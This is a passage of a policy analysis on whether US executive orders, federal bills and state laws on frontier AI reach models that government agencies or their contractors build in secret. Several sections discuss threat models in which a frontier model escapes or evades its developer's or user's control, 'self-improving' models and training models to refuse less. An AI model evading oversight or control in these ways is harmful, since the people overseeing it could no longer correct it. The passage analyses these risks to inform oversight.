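Deleting the exclusion would help the people these systems affect, but it would do little about a dangerous training run. The safeguards in M-25-21 apply to uses that affect rights or safety, and they don't include a test of whether a frontier model is safe to train further.

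### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Trump administration responded mainly with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under section 3(a) of the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. A model that reaches a threshold based on these measurements becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination and has to consult several other officials, but doesn't need their agreement.

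It isn't quite clear what the director determines. As written, he sets the threshold, and a later clause has developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, takes him to do both, and objects that whoever sets a standard shouldn't also judge who meets it, with no outside validation.

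Section 3(b) sets up a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. This period comes before the first limited release, perhaps to a few banks and software firms, rather than before the public launch. The order requires the framework to include conditions on use, confidentiality and security, but doesn't otherwise specify what the government may do with its access.

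Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause doesn't forbid officials to use powers they have under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service says the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. It also notes that Biden's order was partly about whether AI systems act on human values, while Trump's is mostly about security threats such as cyberattacks. A model that was mediocre at hacking but hard to control would not be covered. However, the strongest general models have also tended to be the best at hacking, so a cyber threshold may catch most of them.

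The order has no provision for reviewing models that the government builds. Section 2 mentions national security systems and Pentagon networks, but only as systems to protect from hackers. Section 3 sets up a review between the government and "AI developers", with a 30-day period that depends on a planned release. If an intelligence agency trained a model for its own use, there would be no release date, so the 30 days would never begin.

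### Models that stay inside the company

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* argues that private developers can also fall outside the review. The institute is a think tank close to the administration, and it supports the June order. It says the best models in the world are those a company has just finished training and has shown only to its own staff. It estimates that these "undisclosed models" were about two months ahead of any public model in early 2026. The gap can be longer. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. During the gap, companies prepare the model for customers while their engineers use it to build the next one.

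The institute also points to Safe Superintelligence, a company that an OpenAI co-founder set up to build superhuman AI. The company has never released a model, so a review that depends on releases would not cover it.

There is a possible answer in the order's own words. Section 3(b) lets developers ask whether models "under development" meet the threshold. The institute concedes this, but it isn't clear whether asking leads to any testing, or at what stage. It offers three remedies:

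- Officials could interpret the existing clause to mean that they get access as soon as a model matches or beats the company's best.
- The president could make that access compulsory for the top companies.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their undisclosed models can do and how much compute they devote to running them.

The last of these closely resembles the reporting duty that Trump revoked in January 2025. Through the reports Biden required, the government would have learned about a large training run before it finished, but not directly about every later use of the model inside the company.

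The institute worries mainly about espionage and about officials being the last to know, so all three of its remedies apply to companies, whose reports would go to the NSA, the Treasury and the government's AI testing centre. Yet its central claim, that a model's security implications begin when it is trained, is true of any builder, including the Pentagon. The institute doesn't discuss government models, perhaps because it assumes that the government already knows what its own agencies are doing. Parts of the government do know, but the order doesn't ensure that anyone outside the agency concerned does.

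### Ten days later

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He used export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to stop the company from providing two models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with weaker abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Anthropic responded by cutting off every user, including Americans.

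According to the America First Policy Institute, officials acted because users could remove the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, and because they feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would do so. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic supply both models to selected partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable. It also lifted those on Mythos. The institute points out that the letter named only those two models, so it would not have covered a stronger successor. Some reports suggest that Anthropic finished training one in late June. Under the letter's wording, foreign staff could have used such a model while the older one was off limits.

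OpenAI then launched its next model, GPT-5.6, as a limited preview, saying the government had requested this. On 29 June, the journalist Timothy Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) took this as evidence that Anthropic had not been a special case. The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, has made the fullest argument that voluntary review has become licensing, first in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and then on the legal site Lawfare. He thinks that no single step amounts to a licence but that together they do, since a company that has watched a rival lose its best product will treat a request as an order. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to a president deciding alone, under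 unpublished criteria, with no way to challenge the decision in court.

Conner calls the June events a "stark contradiction" of the order. The criticism is fair politically but doubtful legally, because Commerce relied on a separate statute, not on anything in section 3. It is also a little early to call the system a licence. The government has shown that it can stop a release, but the public record contains only two withdrawn models, both from Anthropic, and one launch delayed by less than two weeks. No company has yet tested what happens if it firmly refuses a request.

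The episode shows how far presidential power over civilian AI reaches when officials want to use it. They needed no new law, and their action took effect within hours. But the power they used concerns who may receive a technology, so it does not obviously apply to an American agency that keeps its own model in the United States.

### A separate memorandum for the security agencies

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), on 5 June. The "enterprise" includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and every other agency that builds or runs national security systems or has some other part in national security. This clearly includes the Energy Department, which looks after nuclear weapons.

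Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the 2024 framework, with its public list of banned uses. Existing Pentagon policies stayed in force, but agencies had to align them with the new text.

Section 3(c) orders OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets security rules for those systems, to issue a replacement policy within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The policy must cover "governance of AI use in national security systems" and include reporting requirements. It "should maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

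This could be a serious set of rules, because a faithful copy of M-25-21 would bring testing, monitoring and impact assessments to intelligence work that has rarely had a common standard for them. But the agencies concerned help decide what is appropriate. The instruction also concerns the *use* of AI in these systems, while elsewhere the memorandum allows agencies to develop AI internally. A policy that followed the wording strictly might not cover a model until someone used it.

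Section 3(d) orders a classified annex by the same date, "to address sensitive national security issues", without specifying which ones. Memorandum 25 also had a classified annex, so the new one isn't a sign of anything sinister, but it means outsiders can't work out the directive's full content from the published text.

NSPM-11 requires the AI that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement is sensible for nearly every military system, but it fits a critical attempt badly because no corrective action could follow a failure. The memorandum also doesn't require anyone to find out beforehand whether an attempt is critical.

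Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, assess the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). Horowitz finds more continuity than change. He approves of the fact that the Biden and Trump administrations both wanted human commanders to remain responsible for what AI does. But he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out, since a chain of command restrains AI only if those at the top accept limits themselves. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main elements into law. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and the next president can replace it as easily as Trump replaced Biden's.

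### Who examines whom

Nguyen also identifies the change that matters most for civilian developers. Under Biden, companies voluntarily submitted their frontier models to NIST, a civilian body, for testing. The new approach moves testing into the national security agencies. Combined with the June order, this makes oversight lopsided, because a defence agency decides which civilian models deserve scrutiny, while neither June text assigns a civilian regulator to examine a defence agency's models.

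The change from 2024 is smaller than it may seem. Memorandum 25 had already asked the NSA to run classified tests of whether AI models could help hackers, and the Energy Department to test for nuclear risks. The June order still gives civilian bodies a role, as the Treasury and CISA help to design the review and the Commerce Department is consulted through NIST. On the military side, OMB, a civilian office, co-writes the new governance policy and may receive some of the reports. However, helping to write a policy is very different from examining and testing a model.

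There is a good argument for putting the NSA in charge of the civilian side. It employs some of the world's best hackers, its staff have clearances, and a public test of hacking ability would show adversaries which skills the US can measure. But the NSA would be an odd judge because it is a customer for hacking tools as well as a defender against them, and NSPM-11 directs the NSA's part of the government to get the most advanced models "without delay".

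The NSA director is also the national manager for national security systems. NSPM-11 already refers to that authority, and a further Trump policy in June restated it and re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*. The same official now decides which private models count as dangerous and has special responsibility for the security of the systems that M-25-21 leaves out.

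The US already has an agency with the skills and clearances to inspect frontier models, which is the hardest part of an inspectorate to build. But the agency sits inside the Pentagon, so if a consolidation regime relied on it to police military AI projects, the Pentagon would be policing itself.

### What the public could read by December 2026

Both June texts are public. The documents that were supposed to give them content mostly aren't.

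The administration finished the voluntary framework around the start of August. On 4 August, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the details. In comments published by Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House still hadn't released it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

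Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) lists the group's questions, including which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on. The White House science office released 132 pages in mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus published images of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). He found many pages of grey redactions and the names of two officials who had joined the discussions.

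On 30 October the government went further and withheld a batch of 30 records entirely. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an index that confirms the framework exists. It is a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The government cites the exemptions for classified information, for material that other statutes protect and for internal deliberations. Keeping the hacking threshold secret is easy to defend, since publishing it would help a developer stay just under it, but that doesn't explain why the list of participating companies or the legal basis should be secret. Classification used to separate the military track from the civilian one, but it now covers much of the civilian track too.

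On the national security side, neither the governance policy under section 3(c) nor the annex appears to be public as of early December, three months after both were due. The annex was never meant to be public. The policy may be in force inside the agencies or it may be late, and outsiders cannot tell which.

On 29 September the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The accord isn't binding. On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI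 Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The report describes a deal with frontier labs and doesn't mention auditors for models that the government trains itself.

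## Do US frontier AI laws and bills reach government models?

Three US states have laws on frontier models, and a president cannot revoke those laws alone. Members of Congress have also proposed two federal bills that could go further. None of these laws or bills broadly excludes defence, as the EU AI Act does. Whether they cover a military model depends on how they use ordinary words such as "person", "entity" and "activity".

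All three state laws and the more detailed federal bill set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations, so a model that a contractor trained with more than that and supplied only to the Pentagon would be large enough to meet each threshold.

### Who counts as a developer under the FRONTIER Act?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is the more detailed bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive reports from frontier developers and write some of the rules they must follow.

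The bill defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or started to. The model must also be available or in use in that commerce. The wording about commerce echoes the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress much of its power over business, and it doesn't exempt defence firms. The contractor is in interstate commerce because it buys chips from other states and sells to a customer in Virginia. It might argue that a model still in training isn't yet available or in use, but that argument is weak because the bill counts companies that have only begun training as developers and lets the Commerce Department suspend a model's development.

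An agency that trained its own model would very probably fall outside the bill. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute doesn't include the government unless Congress makes that clear. In 2019 the Supreme Court relied on this presumption to rule that the Postal Service couldn't use a patent-challenge procedure open to any "person". "Entity" is a wider word, and the bill leaves it undefined, so the presumption doesn't settle the matter. But the rest of the bill fits only companies. Duties grow with gross revenue, developers have to list their owners, and the Attorney General enforces the rules by suing, which the Justice Department doesn't normally do to the Pentagon. (Congress deals with the Pentagon's own AI in separate legislation.)

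### "Lawful activity of the Federal Government"

Much of the bill depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon such as a pathogen, by acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

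The exclusion makes sense for intentional military action. Armies lawfully kill more than 50 people in wars, and it would be odd to make a supplier treat its customer's operations as a safety failure. But the wording isn't limited to weapons. If the Pentagon lawfully ran a model and the model escaped, the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that the risk came from a lawful federal activity, running the model. The better answer is that an escape isn't a government activity, and that the definition lists evading a *user* among the dangers it covers, but a court wouldn't have to read the text that way.

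Under the Pentagon's reading, the exclusion would weaken the developer's safety plan, its reports on internal use and the government's emergency powers, which all depend on catastrophic risk. The bill would still require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has happened. Losing control of a frontier model counts even if nobody is hurt, so the contractor would have to report losing control of the Pentagon's model whatever the exclusion means.

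### Deferral and exemption

A developer normally has to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. Section 4(d)(3) lets a developer delay publication when a deployment is confidential "for reasons of security or national security". The developer must instead send the report to the Under Secretary before or at deployment, and publish it once it deploys the model without those confidentiality terms.

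An exempt contractor would not have to assess the model or write anything down, so an investigator might have no document to start from after an accident. A deferral changes who reads the report first, but the contractor still has to write it on time, a civilian official still gets it, and every other duty in the bill still applies.

The two may look identical to the public, since a model that only the Pentagon uses might never be openly deployed. The developer can defer without anyone's approval, and "security" alone is a sufficient reason, so a company could also use the clause for a private preview with a few banks. The definition of "deploy" creates a further delay because it excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. The contractor could therefore argue that a long Pentagon trial doesn't trigger even the private report.

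Classification is a harder problem because a contractor can't pass classified information to the Commerce Department just because an AI law requires a report. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the Pentagon objects. It requires the Under Secretary to restrict some reports to staff who need to know, but it has no procedure for clearances. The deferral would give a civilian official a right to the report, but the Pentagon could still decide how much of it the official could read.

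### The rest of the bill

Sections 4(g) to 9 contain no clause on government contracts, so a defence contractor would owe whatever any other company of its size owes. The duties increase in two steps:

- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It has to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the Under Secretary and regularly report on risks from internal use.
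- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It also has to hire an independent verification organisation, a private inspector that Commerce has licensed.

A specialist firm could stay below both thresholds, because a single training run slightly above 10^26 operations can cost far less than a billion dollars. It would have to produce little more than the transparency report and incident reports. If one of the big AI companies took the contract, its Pentagon model would be subject to all the duties.

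The drafters don't seem to have thought much about secret models. The yearly auditor has to accept rules that protect national security, such as reading documents only on the developer's premises. The verification organisation, which examines the largest developers more closely, only has to accept rules that protect trade secrets and business information. If the drafters had expected it to inspect classified work, they would surely have mentioned national security there too.

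Section 8, the most powerful provision, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could face ten years in prison.

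On paper, then, a civilian official could halt a training run that a contractor was doing for the Pentagon. No state law gives anyone that power, and neither does the voluntary review in Trump's June order. A Secretary might not use it, since he or she serves the same president who commands the armed forces, and the Pentagon would cite the exclusion for federal activity. The Secretary would have to notify the congressional committees for commerce, energy and the judiciary, but not those for the armed services or intelligence.

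Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to use export controls as Commerce did against Anthropic in June. Read literally, the clause might even require a Pentagon contracting officer to go through Commerce before ordering a contractor to abandon a dangerous run for that reason. This is presumably unintended, and the officer could probably find another reason to stop the work.

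As of early September, LegiScan's bill-tracking entry *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will expire if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws based on nearly the same template, and Congress borrowed much of its wording from them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The laws differ on some details that affect Pentagon contractors.

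| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who can be a developer | A "person", which the act doesn't define | Only nongovernmental people and bodies | Only nongovernmental people and bodies |
| Federal contracts | The act yields where it "strictly conflicts" with one | No clause | No clause |
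| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

A federal agency that trains its own model is not a developer under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* or the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, because both laws limit the term to nongovernmental bodies. New York also exempted university research and Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium.

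Our contractor, by contrast, is a "person" in all three states. Only the RAISE Act expressly limits its whole scope to models with a connection to the state, meaning those developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If the contractor trained its model in Texas and the Pentagon ran it in Virginia, the act would not apply.

California's act reaches further, but has the most explicit concession to the federal government. Under a clause reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, the act doesn't apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. This lifts only the duties that conflict with the contract. If a Pentagon contract forbids publication, the contractor doesn't have to publish its transparency report, but it still has to send incident reports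 to the state's emergency office, which keeps them confidential. If the contract forbids disclosure to anyone, it doesn't have to send those reports either. In effect, the Pentagon can decide through the terms of each contract which duties the contractor is exempt from.

The clause covers contracts between a federal body and the developer, so a developer working as a subcontractor to a larger defence firm may not be able to rely on it. Without a conflicting contract, California would let a developer redact its report for national security but not defer publishing it. The developer would also have to explain the redactions as far as secrecy allowed.

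This clause also helps to interpret the federal-activity exclusion, which an analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists among the changes legislators made to an earlier version of the bill. If "lawful activity of the federal government" already covered everything contractors do for the government, much of the contract clause would be unnecessary. The more natural reading is that a contractor's own training run isn't federal activity. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same exclusion but has no contract clause, so a contractor would have a weaker argument for not complying with that bill than it has in California.

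### Why states can't simply regulate the Pentagon

State legislators had little choice about leaving federal agencies out. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the federal government's bank, and courts have since held that a state can't tax or regulate the federal government directly unless Congress consents.

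Contractors get less protection from state law than federal agencies do. States can usually apply general laws to them, as long as the law doesn't obstruct federal work or treat contractors worse because they work for the government. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site, but not for other workers, to claim compensation. A frontier AI law that treats all developers alike is less likely to be struck down on those grounds. But a state could not make a contractor hand over classified information, because federal secrecy rules would override state law. In New York and Illinois, the contractor would therefore have to report on the unclassified part of its work. From 2028, if the contractor's yearly revenue exceeded $500 million, an auditor in Illinois would be entitled to the materials needed to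 check it, but would still need federal permission to read the classified ones.

State requirements of this kind may not last. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose, audit or report incidents involving catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Pentagon's contractor would trade California's escape clause for oversight by one federal official who could read its reports and, through the Secretary, stop its work.

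### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest measure. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place, and that agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

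The contractor would be covered immediately. It is an entity, the summary has no exception for government customers, and a strong frontier model might already meet the definition, which requires only that a system *match* people.

The bill's summary doesn't mention federal agencies or the armed forces, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could build what its contractor could not. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September before releasing its full text. The bill's aims suggest that it would cover the government too, since it would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, and other governments would be unlikely to accept that from a country that exempted its own military. However, the penalties suggest that the government might be exempt. Companies would face dissolution and individuals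 up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Those penalties apply to private people, while US law allows the government to make nuclear weapons.

If the ban followed the nuclear model, it would leave a protected channel for any agency with enough chips and staff. A sentence naming federal agencies and the armed forces would remove the doubt about whether the ban covers them. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill expires with this Congress in January unless it becomes law first.

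## What frontier AI work do governments do behind classification?

A law that leaves federal agencies free to build superintelligence is dangerous only if some agency is able to try. Most of what the public knows about classified AI concerns the United States. It comes from official announcements, contracts that journalists obtained in court, and officials' remarks at conferences.

Governments can do four things with frontier AI in secret. They can run a company's existing model on a classified network, train such a model further on military data, pay a contractor to make a separate model for the state, or pre-train a frontier model of their own. There is solid evidence that the US runs companies' models on classified networks, but no public evidence of any government pre-training a frontier model.

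### Running a company's model on secret networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". It listed SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's label for networks that handle secret data, and Impact Level 7. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

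Some of the eight companies are there mainly to supply datacentres. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and said the Pentagon had also signed up open-source suppliers, a new effort. That matters because the maker of an open model can't withdraw copies of the weights that others already have.

The announcement is good evidence that the agreements existed, but not of what was running. Some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the Pentagon gave no start dates or prices.

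By September, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, Michael told reporters. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that soldiers who use Maven, the data firm Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting, had been trying newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

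OpenAI has published more than its rivals about its terms. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says its models run only in the cloud, it controls the safety software around them, and it won't supply "guardrails off" models. OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the military users. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The account is detailed but partial, because OpenAI published it to defend an unpopular deal.

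Three months later, in section 2(c) of his national security memorandum NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to make sure that no company could "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI had said it would keep updating its safety software at its own discretion. How the two sides have reconciled these positions isn't public.

Agencies sometimes get a model before the public does. In May the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had not yet released publicly. But most government staff get models later than the public. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Section 4(a) of NSPM-11 orders agencies to change how they buy AI to close the "capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce.

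More than 1.6 million Pentagon staff had used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, by June, according to its AI office (CDAO, 2026). This much-quoted figure doesn't measure the use of AI on secret networks, because GenAI.mil is for unclassified work.

### Training a model on military data

As of March 2026, the Pentagon's language models read classified documents to answer questions but are not trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to change this, summarising an MIT Technology Review report that quoted a US defence official. Reading a document leaves a model's weights unchanged, but training on it alters the weights, which may then retain some of the secret information.

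Under the plan, a company such as OpenAI or xAI would place a copy of its model in an accredited datacentre and train it there on classified material, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. The only evidence is one official's statement of intent, and nothing public since then shows that the training has started.

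Reports of "military-tuned" models in September establish that military versions of commercial models exist, but not that anyone trained them on military data. Vincent (2026) uses the phrase for the versions on GenAI.mil, and reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August. Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes the Pentagon's release, which describes "ChatGPT Mil" as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work" such as planning and logistics. A company can tailor a chatbot without further training by giving it standing instructions and connecting it to the right files.

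In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and received more than 400 pages. All four contracts include the aim of "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. To inform how they developed their technology, the companies could receive briefings on missions and threats, and test sets based on military tasks. This refinement could mean further training, or that engineers learned what the military wanted and improved the next general model accordingly. In the second case, some of the military's influence would reach civilian users too.

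### Separate models for the state

In June 2025 Anthropic announced custom models for US national security customers only. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), agencies "at the highest level" were already using them. The models refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at the languages that matter to intelligence work. Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could run in top-secret settings. Anthropic says they went through the same safety testing as its other models.

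Claude Gov is the best-documented case of a contractor making a distinct model for a state, though it too was probably fine-tuned from an existing model. Anthropic doesn't describe how it made the models, but the improvements it lists are the kind that further training can provide, and a company is unlikely to pay for a new pre-training run just to improve how a model handles classified documents.

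The Pentagon also wanted a special version from OpenAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the released papers include a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI accepts that the Pentagon asked for this, but says that the document was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract leaves it out.

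Reducing a model's refusals changes what it will do for its user without making it more capable. This matters a great deal for misuse and less for whether the model might escape human control. But training a model to comply more readily may also weaken other behaviors that its developers wanted to keep, and outsiders can't test a model that only cleared staff may use.

None of these cases shows a contractor pre-training a new frontier model for one government customer, the scenario that was so hard to handle under the EU and US definitions. As far as is publicly known, that scenario is still hypothetical.

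### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the government programme that looks most like a state AI project. Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and it involves all 17 of the department's national laboratories. The White House wants it to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). One of its partners is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons.

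The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has substantial funding by the standards of public science. In July, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) put the launch at $5 billion. On 8 October, companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The department announced its latest awards the same day, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), describes the aim as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science".

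The published plans are much more modest than the slogan suggests. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the project is producing "tuned frontier reasoning models" for the department and the NNSA, foundation models for particular scientific fields, and AI agents that plan and run research. The agents are "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". So the department plans to adapt companies' general models and train narrower ones itself.

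The weapons work is harder to assess. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* argues that the Genesis Mission's first public challenges don't match its billing as a push for scientific discovery. In a notice with replies due by 23 January 2026, the NNSA asked industry about "Classified AI Development and Deployment", training data and ways to enhance models. It also mentioned developing "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering".

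The term "self-improving" is alarming to anyone worried about losing control of AI. It may only mean that engineers feed new simulation results back into a physics model, which is ordinary practice, or it could mean a system that improves its own code or training. The notice doesn't define the term, and it is a request for information, not a contract. By July the NNSA was planning to combine shared AI computing with its own research challenges, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026), but the public has no list of what the agency has built.

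### What NSPM-11 permits and orders

Section 2(b) of NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI first. Where a commercial product isn't appropriate "due to security or mission limitations", they may customise one or "develop AI technologies internally". They should share what they build with other national security agencies where possible.

The permission has no upper limit, so it covers both a translation tool and a 10^27-operation training run. The published text does not require an agency to notify anyone before it starts a large run, although the classified annex or the unpublished governance policy might.

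Section 4(b) ordered the White House science adviser and the budget director to draw up a roadmap by 3 September 2026 for giving the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies enough computing power, and to work with those agencies on it. The roadmap should include new high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a test range for AI in national security work. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* says these facilities are meant to "run" future AI systems. Running a model for thousands of analysts takes a great many chips, and engineers can train models on much the same chips, so the stated purpose doesn't prevent an agency from using them for training later.

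The section also includes the condition "subject to the availability of appropriations", so nothing gets built unless Congress funds it. A useful roadmap would have to give the sizes and locations of secret datacentres, so it may well stay secret too.

The Genesis Mission is advertised as a boost for science, but in Section 4(d) the president also orders the Energy Secretary to use it to develop ways of applying AI to national security missions, including through partnerships with companies.

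### Could a government train a frontier model today?

The answer depends on whether "frontier" means the legal threshold or the best models of the day.

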